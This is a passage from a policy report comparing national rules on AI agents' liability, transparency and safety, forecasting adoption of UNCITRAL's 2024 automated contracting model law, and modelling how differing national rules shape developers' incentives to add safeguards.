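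The US government has meanwhile relied on voluntary commitments from companies, set out in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which was signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards they should audit against are settled.

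Rules in the four Asian countries range from binding approval procedures to advice. In China, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules apply only to services for the public, so they do not cover a factory that uses an agent internally. South Korea requires risk management and human oversight for high-impact AI, and additional safety measures for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

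Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no penalties. The government can investigate harmful uses and give guidance, and it expects companies to cooperate. Singapore has written the most specific advice on agents, although companies don't have to follow it. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data, testing it before use and requiring a person's approval at important points. Much the same precautions could have stopped the order for 20,000 bearings.

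### The jurisdictions compared

| Jurisdiction | Who pays for loss | What consumers must be told | Testing and oversight | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Manufacturer, without proof of fault, for injury and damage to private property or data; national law for the rest | That they are dealing with AI; under the proposal, also the agent's conflicts of interest | The most powerful models now; high-risk uses from December 2027 or August 2028 | Law, except the Digital Fairness Act, which is a bill |
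| United States | Mostly state law; California rules out the defense that the AI acted autonomously | Depends on the state | Safety frameworks and incident reports in California, and from 2027 in New York; outside auditors for six companies | State law; the Accord is voluntary and Delaware's entity only a proposal |
| China | A provider at fault, under the Hangzhou ruling | Labels on AI-generated content | Security assessment and registration for some public services | Law, though other courts need not follow the ruling |
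| South Korea | General civil law | Advance notice of generative or high-impact AI | Risk management and oversight for high-impact AI; extra duties for very large models | Law, with fines initially suspended |
| Japan | General civil law | No general duty specific to AI | Government investigations and guidance | Law without penalties, plus voluntary guidelines |
| Singapore | Contract and negligence law | Advice to inform users about what an agent can do | Advice on limits, tests and human approval | Voluntary |
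| Russia | Undecided | Undecided, apart from plans to identify the agent and its operator | Planned trial under special rules | Draft strategy |

### The Council of Europe's convention

One treaty addresses AI across several of these jurisdictions. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Ten parties signed that day, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

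Only the EU has ratified the AI convention, on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe announced. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no other ratification by late October. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to a Council of Europe release. If the remaining ratifications had all arrived on 5 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

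The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's own member states has signed separately. Unless another Council member signs, the three will have to come from the 15 that already have, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but also Andorra and San Marino. The United States signed less than five months before a change of administration. Japan has also signed, while China, South Korea, Singapore and Russia have not.

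The convention requires each party to ensure that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* outlines the convention's chapters on legal remedies, managing risks and impacts, and cooperation and oversight. The convention also provides that, where appropriate, people should be told that they are dealing with an AI system. It has no rule on who pays for a commercial loss.

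The convention's obligations apply directly to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the same obligations or take different measures that fit the convention's purpose. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU intends to comply through the AI Act, but ten weeks after ratifying the convention it postponed the Act's high-risk duties, which are part of how it plans to comply. If the convention enters into force soon, it will probably align countries' stated principles more than their rules on AI agents.

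### Where the rules agree and where they collide

The strongest agreement is that a person or company must answer for what an AI system does. California bars companies from blaming an autonomous system, the Ninth Circuit looked to the user, and the Hangzhou court denied that AI could be a legal subject. Even Delaware's plan partly fits, because a company would answer for the agent's actions. But the laws compared here differ on whether the user, the supplier or the model's developer is responsible.

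Jurisdictions also broadly agree that people should know when they are dealing with AI, and that developers of the largest models should assess the dangers and report serious incidents. The rules differ mostly in their details. The EU's threshold for a powerful model is a tenth of South Korea's, and New York requires some reports within three days, while California allows two weeks. A developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest version, although this will take a lot of legal work.

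That solution does not work for liability, because carefully written notices don't change who pays. If an agent destroys a consumer's photographs, the EU's new rules may require compensation without proof of fault. A court that followed the Hangzhou ruling would first require evidence that the provider had been careless. The supplier can insure against both outcomes but can't remove the difference between them.

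True conflicts, in which obeying one law breaks another, seem to be rare. The clearest example concerns access to evidence. The EU's AI Office can order a provider to explain its system and hand over documents, and can fine it for refusing. China's Data Security Law prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without official approval. If Chinese officials regarded the AI Office as such an authority and withheld approval, a Chinese company selling an agent in Europe would have to break either EU or Chinese law.

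Federal and state law could also conflict within the United States. The executive order of December 2025 asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that require changes to an AI's truthful output conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. On this theory, a company that changed its system to comply with a state's anti-discrimination law might be deceiving its customers under federal law. The theory is contentious, and courts would have to decide whether the conflict exists.

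The Digital Fairness Act could create a third conflict. It would entitle consumers to switch off confirmations altogether. If another country required a person to approve every large purchase, an agent could not comply with both laws when serving a buyer protected by both. None of the countries in the table has such a general requirement, and the Act's drafters could still avoid the conflict by adding an exception for stricter foreign rules.

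### What has changed since 2024

Countries have moved closer on transparency. In early 2024, binding duties to disclose the use of AI were scattered and mostly narrow. By the end of 2026, the EU, China and South Korea all had general rules in force. Rules for the largest models also spread from the EU to South Korea, California and New York. The Accord adds a voluntary version for six companies.

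The vocabulary is converging too. The Digital Fairness Act uses UNCITRAL's term "automated system", although the Act's definition refers to "making decisions", a phrase UNCITRAL deliberately avoided.

Rules on high-risk uses of AI have become more similar across jurisdictions, mainly because the EU delayed its own. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in May 2024 and also postponed it the following year. If the EU's duties do start in December 2027, the gap between Europe and countries such as Japan and Singapore will widen again, even if the Asian rules stay the same.

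Liability rules have diverged across jurisdictions. The EU now treats software as a product, the Hangzhou court has treated a chatbot as a service, and South Korea and Japan have kept definitions written for physical goods. Within the EU, the new product liability directive will make claims for injury and property damage more alike. Claims based on fault, such as the pump maker's claim against its supplier, still vary as much as before because the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive.

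## Forecasting convergence from the adoption record

The dates on which states adopted earlier trade texts support a rough forecast of when they might share rules on AI agents. The forecast makes four assumptions:

- Past adoption rates are a useful guide to new texts.
- The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting will spread much as UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce did.
- Liability and safety rules need separate estimates, because they face different obstacles.
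- AI itself will not change the pace of lawmaking.

The first three hold up fairly well, but the fourth could easily fail. The yearly counts, weights, projections and probabilities below are this report's own unless the sentence cites a source.

### Whether old adoption rates predict new ones

One test is to forecast the adoption of texts whose results are already known. The table shows how many states had adopted each of UNCITRAL's digital texts after four and six years, using the corrected dates for electronic commerce.

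| Text | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic commerce model law (1996) | 16 | 30 |
| Electronic signatures model law (2001) | 7 | 13 |
| Electronic Communications Convention (2005) | 0 | 2 |
| Transferable records model law (2017) | 6 | 8 |
| Identity management model law (2022) | 0 | – |

Suppose a forecaster had known the six-year totals of all the earlier texts and used their average to predict the total for each new one. The forecasts would have been 30 states for electronic signatures, about 22 for the convention and 15 for transferable records. The actual totals were 13, 2 and 8. The forecast for the convention would have been about 11 times the actual total, and the other two would have been about double.

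The record is therefore more useful for ruling out extreme forecasts than for producing a precise number. No digital text has reached more than 30 states in six years, so anyone who expects most of the world to enact the 2024 law by 2030 needs a reason to think it will spread much faster than earlier texts did. The test also suggests giving the slower texts more weight than a simple average would.

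### Which earlier texts the 2024 law resembles

UNCITRAL groups the 2024 law with its earlier digital texts. A 2026 UNCITRAL note lists it as the sixth of the "UNCITRAL texts on electronic commerce" that the secretariat is merging. When UNCITRAL finalized the law, the UN Information Service (2024) described it as a supplement to existing laws on electronic transactions.

States tend to adopt such supplements when they are already passing a general law on electronic commerce. UNCITRAL lists 40 states for the electronic signatures law, and it gives at least 29 of them the same year for the electronic commerce law. The years also match for 8 of the 13 states listed for the transferable records law. The spread of the 2024 law will thus depend partly on how often parliaments reopen their electronic commerce statutes.

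One reason to doubt the comparison is that governments may share Kern's view that the earlier texts do not deal adequately with AI's autonomy. They may then leave automated contracting to whoever is writing their AI legislation, which could take longer than a routine update.

The other reason is that the 2024 law is less urgent than some of its predecessors. In many countries, a rule requiring paper could block an electronic contract or an electronic bill of lading until the legislature changed it. By contrast, courts would probably already enforce most contracts between AI agents. The pump maker's dispute over 20,000 bearings would be easier to decide under the model law, but companies can trade without it. The 2024 law looks more like the Electronic Communications Convention, which clarified matters that many national laws had already settled.

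### Adopting states in 2030, 2035 and 2045

UNCITRAL finalized the law in 2024, so the end of 2030 corresponds to the sixth year after an earlier text was finalized, 2035 to the eleventh, and 2045 to the twenty-first.

The transferable records law is only nine years old, so its later totals must be projected. By the end of 2025, 13 states had adopted it, leaving 180 of the 193 UN members. From 2021 to 2025, an average of 1.3% of the remaining states adopted it each year. If that rate continues, about 173 states (180 × 0.987³) will remain when the law is 11 years old and about 152 (180 × 0.987¹³) when it is 21, which would bring the total number of adoptions to 20 and 41.

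| Text | After 2 years | After 6 years (2030) | After 11 years (2035) | After 21 years (2045) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic commerce | 1 at most | 30 | 44 | 74 |
| Electronic signatures | 4 | 13 | 28 | 39 |
| Transferable records | 1 | 8 | 20 (projected) | 41 (projected) |

The projection may be too high because events during those five years pushed governments toward paperless trade. *Digital trade law*, a survey by the trade finance magazine GTR, explains that the pandemic exposed the weaknesses of sending paper documents by courier, and that the G7 countries committed to paperless trade in 2021. Nothing comparable has pushed governments toward rules on automated contracts.

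The 2024 law on automated contracting apparently had no enactments after two years. UNCITRAL (2026) reported six enactments of its model laws for 2025, three on transferable records, two on cross-border insolvency and one on electronic commerce. The Marshall Islands enacted the electronic commerce and transferable records laws that year, but UNCITRAL does not list it as having enacted the automated contracting law. The country's bill may have been too far advanced to include a text finalized the year before.

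To allow for this start, subtract from each curve the states that had adopted by the second year. That leaves 29, 43 and 73 for electronic commerce, 9, 24 and 35 for electronic signatures, and 7, 19 and 40 for transferable records. Electronic commerce gets a weight of 20%, because it was the first text of its kind and arrived just as online trade took off. The other two get 40% each:

- 2030: (0.2 × 29) + (0.4 × 9) + (0.4 × 7) = 12.2
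- 2035: (0.2 × 43) + (0.4 × 24) + (0.4 × 19) = 25.8
- 2045: (0.2 × 73) + (0.4 × 35) + (0.4 × 40) = 44.6

These figures are still too high, because all three curves come from texts that gained a fair number of adopters. Two of the five earlier digital texts, the Electronic Communications Convention and the identity management law, gained adopters much more slowly. That proportion would suggest a 40% chance that adoption of the 2024 law will also be slow. The absence of recorded adoptions in its first two years raises the chance to perhaps 50%. The increase is modest because UNCITRAL's records lag behind actual adoptions, and because the electronic commerce law had at most one adopter at the same age.

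If the slow path follows the convention, which had two parties after six years, seven after ten and 21 after 20, giving each path half the weight produces the central estimates:

| End of year | Calculation | Central estimate (own) | 80% range (own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | (12.2 + 2) ÷ 2 | 7 states | 0 to 15 |
| 2035 | (25.8 + 7) ÷ 2 | 16 states | 2 to 35 |
| 2045 | (44.6 + 21) ÷ 2 | 33 states | 8 to 60 |

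The ranges are judgments, and they are wide because the central estimate averages two different futures, one in which the law becomes a normal part of electronic commerce statutes and one in which most governments ignore it. The estimate for 2035 depends more on the chance of the slow path than on the weights given to the three curves. Weighting the curves equally raises it from 16 to 18, while changing the chance of the slow path to 30% raises it to 20 and changing it to 70% lowers it to 13.

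The rate of new legislation provides a rough check on the estimate for 2030. Between 2021 and 2025, 11 countries passed a new or revised national law based on the electronic commerce model, and six of them also covered transferable records. At that pace, about five countries would add the automated contracting rules to a wider bill between 2027 and 2030. Separate bills could double that number, as they did for transferable records, but the transferable records bills had the G7's support. The resulting range of five to ten countries is consistent with a central estimate of seven.

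On the central path, the 10th state would enact the law in 2031 or 2032, the 30th around 2043 and the 50th in the mid-2050s. Convergence on attribution could come earlier, because states can also reach the same answer through their own legislation. Some may already do so by keeping the 1996 model law's attribution rule, but nobody has counted them, and few of the jurisdictions in the ICLRC's comparison followed that rule. For a firm like the pump maker, which runs its own agent, the law is probably somewhat more uniform than the number of enactments alone would indicate.

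### Liability, identity and payment, and safety

The electronic commerce curves are a poor guide to most other rules for AI agents. In a report on digital platforms, UNCITRAL (2026) said that its work does not cover platform regulation or special consumer protections. Another body would have to draft most of the rules that matter to the cyclist whose shopping agent bought 200 bearings, and different interest groups would fight over them.

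The estimates below are rougher than those for automated contracting, because each depends on one or two comparisons.

| Rules | Comparison | Estimate (own) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for injury and property damage | The EU's product liability directive | 40% chance that 50 states hold suppliers of defective software liable without proof of fault by 2045 |
| Liability for purely financial loss | Conventions on carriers' and terminal operators' liability | Under 10% chance that 30 states share a rule by 2045 |
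| Identity and payment, by legislation | Model laws on identity management and transferable records | 35% chance of a 10th state by 2035 |
| Identity and payment, by contract | UCP 600, the bank rules on documentary credits | Common rules among large payment companies in the early 2030s |
| Safety principles | The Council of Europe's AI convention | 65% chance that it is in force by the end of 2029 |
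| Binding safety tests for general-purpose agents | UN vehicle regulations | 10% chance by 2035 that at least two of the EU, the United States and China share them |

Liability for injury and property damage starts with 27 states, because the EU directive covers them. Japan and South Korea already have strict product liability statutes and would mainly need to widen their definition of a product. The total could reach 50 states without a treaty if enough other countries copy the European rule, though they may prefer to protect their software companies.

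Liability for financial loss has no such start, and the record of liability treaties is poor. UNCITRAL still lists its 1991 convention on the liability of terminal operators as not in force, 35 years after a conference approved it. The Hamburg Rules did better, gaining a 10th party after six years and a 30th after 27. If states began work on a convention about losses caused by AI agents in 2028, finished it in 2032 and then followed the Hamburg timetable, the 10th party would join in 2038 and the 30th in 2059.

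The forecast for identity rules depends on when a first state enacts the 2022 model law. The transferable records law took six years to go from its first state to its tenth. If a first state enacted the identity law in 2027 and others followed at that speed, the tenth would do so in 2033. But it may be that no state ever enacts it. The record in payment law is also discouraging. The 1988 convention on international bills of exchange had five parties when UNCITRAL reviewed it in 2014 and is still not in force.

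Private rules should arrive sooner. The International Chamber of Commerce took four years to draft UCP 600 and bring it into use. If payment companies began merging their competing agent protocols in 2027 and took as long, they would finish in 2031. That estimate is optimistic, because the chamber was revising rules that banks already shared, whereas the payment companies would first have to give up their own.

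Broad safety principles are the closest to formal agreement. The Council of Europe's AI convention took roughly two years to negotiate, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a report from the Berlin think tank GPPi. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a list of about 50 treaties from the American advocacy group KEI, puts the median time from agreement to entry into force at 1.86 years for treaties outside intellectual property. The list contains errors, such as a date ten years too late for the ban on landmines, but correcting that one barely changes the median. The AI convention has already taken longer, with one of the five ratifications it needs after 27 months.

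Common tests would take even longer, because governments have no framework treaty for AI agents. If they began negotiating one in 2028, and it took three years to negotiate, two to enter into force, two to draft a first regulation and six months to hear objections, the process would end in mid-2035. Further rules could then follow quickly. Safety rules could therefore spread more slowly than contract rules until the 2030s and then overtake them.

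### Published forecasts of AI treaties

No published forecast appears to cover the spread of the 2024 model law. Existing forecasts concern treaties to control AI development, especially between the United States and China.

The most detailed forecast is *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, a base-rate study from 2023. It examines how long two countries would take to sign an agreement regulating the training of dangerous AI systems after their publics and policy elites had become alarmed about extreme risks. It starts from five groups of past agreements.

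| Reference class | Weight | Average negotiation (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

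The weighted average is 4.5 years. The study shortens this to about four years, with a 90% range of two to eight, mainly because frightened governments should negotiate faster. The average depends heavily on one class, the inspection agreements. The other four classes average 3.3 years.

The forecast assumes that the countries negotiate seriously, and the study gives this only a 40% chance even if the public is alarmed and campaigners push hard. That figure is a judgment, because the study found no good data on how often proposed agreements are reached. The negotiating times have a related weakness because they leave out talks that failed.

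Small groups of forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, have become more pessimistic that the United States and China will both sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* showed a 35% chance that both would sign before 2030, and 59% before 2035. By October 2025, the figures on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* had dropped to 26% and 40%. The same page showed a 16% and 25% chance that both countries would be party to such a treaty by those years. The gap between signing and being party is consistent with the slow ratification of trade conventions.

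Between 19 and 26 people made each of these forecasts, and the latest is more than a year old, so they deserve little weight on their own, but they fit other evidence of doubt. The treaty proposal review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that some experts consider ratification infeasible in the short to medium term, while others think an agreement between two countries might come sooner. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021) gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031.

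These treaty forecasts cannot simply replace the estimates for AI agent rules. A treaty limiting AI training would require two rivals to give up a possible military and economic advantage, and each would want to inspect the other. A government would give up little by enacting a rule on who counts as the buyer when an AI agent places an order, and it could do so without other countries. The treaty forecasts are more relevant to binding safety tests, where they support a low estimate.

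### The forecast beside the pace of AI

METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, mostly in software. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, and METR reports the length at which a system succeeds half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) found that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours.

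The 48 months from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 are enough for about 13 doublings. If the trend continued, AI would by then complete tasks about 10,000 times as long as today's, or roughly 140 years of one person's work, while the central estimate has seven states enacting the 2024 law. Even if the doubling time were twice as long, the increase would be about a hundredfold.

Later analyses support the trend more than the exact task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR's calculation treats uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but one plausible kind of error could make the task lengths 2.3 times too high or too low.

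Success on METR's tasks may also overstate what AI does in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's trend with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated lengths were 33 times those of the tasks AI completed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

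Whichever figures are right, the systems covered by the 2024 law will probably change several times while legislatures debate it. This matters most for rules that describe the technology. A safety test designed for the agents of 2027 could be useless by the time 30 states require it. The attribution rule should remain useful for longer, as the 1999 American rule on electronic agents has, because it depends on who used the system rather than on how the system works.

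The comparison does not show how much harm slow lawmaking will cause, because task length does not measure how many purchases agents make, how often those purchases go wrong or how large the losses are. A doubling time for capability also cannot be compared directly with a count of legislatures. National contract law may be enough for years if companies keep using agents for small, routine orders, but a gap in the law could become expensive well before 2030 if they let agents negotiate large contracts with strangers.

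### What could change the timetable

A disaster could speed up harmonization, as the attacks of September 2001 did for ship and port security. The pandemic may have had a similar, weaker effect on trade law, since one state enacted the transferable records law between 2018 and 2020 and five did so in 2021. But governments respond to the specific harm that has occurred. If AI agents emptied thousands of bank accounts, parliaments would turn to security, payments and compensation before attribution in commercial contracts. Such a disaster might double or triple the chance of common safety tests by 2035 while barely affecting adoption of the 2024 law.

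AI could also help write the rules, but drafting took only two of the nine years between 2022, when the working group received the task, and a 10th enactment in about 2031. Even instant drafting would save less than a quarter of the time.

AI may be more useful in national ministries. A small country with few legislative drafters could use it to compare a model law with its existing statutes and prepare a bill. If a lack of staff is the main obstacle, adoption could move toward the top of the range. A minister would still have to sponsor the bill and find time for it in parliament.

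*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design their AI agents to refuse any action that would breach a chosen treaty. Each government could then show the others that its agents will comply. If this worked, it could allow some safety agreements that distrust now prevents. It would do little for the 2024 law, because governments are not holding back out of fear that other countries will cheat.

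Rivalry between states slows convergence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the incentive to join an agreement may depend heavily on how far the leading state is ahead of the next in AI capability. It notes that states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Without a similar belief about AI, the leading state may not want to give up its advantage, and a state that is behind may fear that limits would keep it there.

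Contract law is less exposed to this problem. UNCITRAL finalized the 2024 law by consensus, and both China and the United States are on its list for electronic commerce. The two countries also approved the same text on automated driving in June 2026, although they are carrying it out differently. Rivalry is therefore a reason for the low estimate on safety tests but only a small risk to the forecast for automated contracting.

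The opposite worry, that states might converge too early on a bad rule, is serious because electronic commerce laws have been slow to change. UNCITRAL marks nine states whose listed law amends an earlier one based on the model. In the seven cases where the earlier law's date is known at least approximately, the amending law came 7 to 18 years later, with a median of 14. At the median pace, a state that enacted a poor attribution rule in 2030 might keep it until about 2044.

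Treaties can be even harder to correct, since a change usually needs the agreement of many parties. New treaties do sometimes replace old ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the example of the 1947 trade agreement GATT, whose rules became part of the agreement that created the World Trade Organization 47 years later, in 1994. A model law is easier to correct because each legislature can amend its own version, though the law then loses some uniformity.

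The danger of locking in an outdated rule also depends on the type of rule. Courts can adapt a general rule for attributing a system's use to someone, but a fixed technical test could require companies to keep checking for failures from a decade earlier. This is a good reason to harmonize attribution rules first and leave safety tests to a body that can revise them.

### Signs to watch

If no state enacts the 2024 law by the end of 2028, it will have matched the identity management law's record. Suppose a text on the slow path has a 60% chance of having no enactments by then, and one on the faster path has a 10% chance. The probability that the 2024 law is on the slow path would then rise from 50% to 86% (0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86), and the estimate for 2035 would fall from 16 states to about 10.

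Other events should change the estimates too. The sizes below are judgments.

| Event | Change to the estimate (own) |
|---|---|
| A first state enacts the 2024 law before the end of 2027 | 2035 estimate rises from 16 states to about 19 |
| Three Commonwealth members enact the automated contracting part of their shared model law by 2029 | 2035 estimate rises to about 25 |
| OHADA passes a uniform act that includes the attribution rule | 17 more states at once |
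| UNCITRAL decides to replace the 2024 law with a merged text | 2030 estimate falls by two or three, and the 2045 estimate rises slightly |
| Courts in two large trading countries reach opposite results on an AI agent's order | All estimates for automated contracting rise slightly |
| UNCITRAL, UNIDROIT or the Hague Conference starts drafting liability rules for AI | Chance of a shared rule on financial loss rises to about 15% |
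| A first state enacts the identity management law | Chance of a 10th state by 2035 rises from 35% to about 50% |
| Governments open talks by 2028 on a treaty that lets a committee update safety rules for AI agents | Chance of common tests by 2035 rises from 10% to about 25% |
| More than a fifth of the parties object to the UN regulation on automated driving by January 2027 | Chance of common tests by 2035 falls to about 5% |

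The Commonwealth may provide the earliest evidence on convergence. In the Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (2025), Secretary-General Shirley Botchwey invites all members to use the text. Members can choose to enact only part of it, so the contents of the first few statutes will matter more than their number.

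## How differing national rules affect incentives for safety

If these forecasts are roughly right, rules for AI agents will still differ between countries in the 2030s. These differences will cost companies legal fees and could make the agents less safe. A developer might settle in whichever country requires the fewest precautions, and governments that want its jobs and taxes might relax their rules to attract it. Economists call this a race to the bottom. A large market with strict rules can have the opposite effect if developers find it easier to follow those rules everywhere.

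### The premises of the race to the bottom

The argument that fragmentation weakens safety has four premises. Developers can choose where to operate. Some countries' rules cost more to follow than others'. Harm can fall abroad, where victims find it hard to recover their losses. And states compete for the industry.

A developer can escape a rule by moving only if the rule depends on where the developer is, and many rules for AI agents depend on where the customer is. The EU's new product liability directive covers software on the EU market, so a developer that moved from Paris to Dubai would still be covered unless it gave up its European customers. Regulatory arbitrage (placing an activity where the rules are less costly to obey) is easier when a company can change regulators and keep its market. Companies can do this even inside the EU, where national authorities run regulatory sandboxes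 (supervised trials) for AI systems. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that developers may choose the sandboxes they consider less strict.

Moving to a country with lighter rules makes financial sense for a developer only if the saving exceeds the cost of moving staff and equipment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight. OpenAI would gain from lighter rules at home, so its warning is weak evidence of what developers would do. The article is skeptical of the warning and calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. China's security assessments for public AI services support that view.

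AI can harm people outside its developer's country. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that people anywhere can use many AI models over the internet, and that AI-written phishing messages can target people in any country. A developer can ignore foreign victims only if they can't collect damages. The New York Convention covers only arbitration awards, and no treaty on court judgments has nearly as many members. A small developer with no assets abroad may therefore have little to fear from a foreign court, while a large one with offices and bank accounts in most big markets has much more to lose.

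Governments compete for AI companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes them as weighing the protection of citizens against innovation and economic competition with other countries. A race to the bottom also requires that governments be willing to give up safety rules and that doing so attract business. The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties could suggest such willingness, but the EU gave practical reasons for the delay, so competition may not have been the main cause.

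### A safeguard in ten countries

Suppose a developer sells the same shopping agent in ten countries of equal size. Each year, the agent has a 10% chance of a fault that causes $10 million of damage in every country. A safeguard that checks unusual orders would cut this chance to 2% and cost $4.5 million a year worldwide. Expected annual damage across the ten countries would fall from $10 million to $2 million, so the safeguard is well worth its cost to them as a group.

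The developer, however, counts only the damage it has to pay for. The table shows its yearly costs, in millions of dollars, if some countries make it liable for all the damage that occurs there and the other countries make it liable for none.

| Countries that impose liability | Cost without the safeguard | Cost with the safeguard | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 + 4.5 = 5.1 | No safeguard |
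| 6 | 6.0 | 1.2 + 4.5 = 5.7 | Safeguard |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.0 + 4.5 = 6.5 | Safeguard |

Each country that imposes liability adds $0.8 million to what the developer saves by installing the safeguard, so the safeguard is worth its cost to the developer only once six countries impose liability. The other four then get a safer agent without passing any law. If five or fewer countries legislate, the agent doesn't change, although their citizens receive compensation.

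Weak enforcement can cancel the benefit of a common law. If victims collect only half of what they are owed, the safeguard saves the developer $0.4 million per country, or $4 million if all ten countries impose liability. This is less than the safeguard costs. Victims would have to collect more than 56% of their losses for a law common to all ten countries to change the developer's decision.

Now suppose the three strict countries are large and have 70% of the customers, and so 70% of the damage. The developer can also sell the safer version only in those countries. Of the safeguard's $4.5 million cost, $1 million is for development, and the rest is running costs that rise with the number of customers covered. Maintaining two versions costs another $2 million.

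| Developer's choice | Three strict countries with 30% of customers | Three strict countries with 70% of customers |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Safeguard only in the strict countries | 4.65 | 6.85 |
| Safeguard everywhere | 5.1 | 5.9 |

In both columns, three countries impose liability. The developer adds the safeguard everywhere if those countries are large and nowhere if they are small. The large-country result depends on the cost of maintaining two versions of the agent. If that cost were only $0.5 million, the developer would add the safeguard only in the three large countries and sell the riskier agent in the other seven.

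The developer could also leave the strict countries, but that would make sense only if it earned little there. If it earned $9 million a year worldwide before these costs, it would leave three strict countries that had 30% of its customers, because it would make $6.3 million without them and $6 million with them. If those countries had 70% of its customers, it would stay, because it would make $2.7 million without them and $3.1 million with them.

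Real developers rarely know the probability of a fault so precisely. If they underestimate it, liability is a weaker incentive than the table shows, and a rule that requires the safeguard may work better.

### How differences can raise standards

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of the EU's rules beyond its borders the "Brussels effect". Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the company's side of it as two decisions: whether to stay in the EU market, and whether to sell the EU version elsewhere too. They expect companies to do both under five conditions:

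- The EU market is large, and multinational companies dominate it.
- The EU's rule is stricter than other countries' rules.
- EU regulators can write workable rules and punish violations.
- Customers keep buying even if the rule makes the product dearer or less capable.
- Maintaining two versions costs more than selling the EU version everywhere.

Rules differ in how easily a developer can comply with them in one country only. If a rule affects an early stage of development, this may require building two separate systems. A notice telling customers that they are talking to AI is easy to show only where it is required. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the AI Act's requirements on risk management and robustness to have more effect outside Europe than its disclosure rules. By the same reasoning, tests of the model inside a shopping agent might spread beyond Europe, but the confirmation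 settings in the proposed Digital Fairness Act probably would not, because a developer could switch them on for European users only.

Companies that already follow a strict rule may also want other governments to adopt it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that their spending on compliance then becomes a barrier to new competitors. This sounds plausible, but Siegmann and Anderljung found that researchers had shown company practice leading to foreign law in this way for only one EU measure, an environmental management and audit scheme.

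Differences also let governments learn from one another. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) reports the view that many separate institutions can try different policies and copy the ones that work. If one country requires a person to approve an AI agent's large purchases and its neighbor does not, the two could compare how often agents place mistaken orders. They can do this only if both record such orders in the same way, so learning from different safety rules may require common reporting rules.

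A common rule can also be weaker than the rules it replaces. Cihon and colleagues describe a choice between wide membership and strict obligations. In the 2015 Paris climate agreement, for example, negotiators cut back the legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

The same thing can happen with the shopping agent. If three large countries impose full liability, the developer installs the safeguard everywhere. If a treaty among all ten countries then replaced their laws with a common rule capping compensation at half the damage, the developer would pay $5 million without the safeguard and $5.5 million with it, so it would remove the safeguard. Whether harmonization makes agents safer depends on how much liability the common rule imposes as well as on how many states accept it.

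### Lenient flags and strict ports

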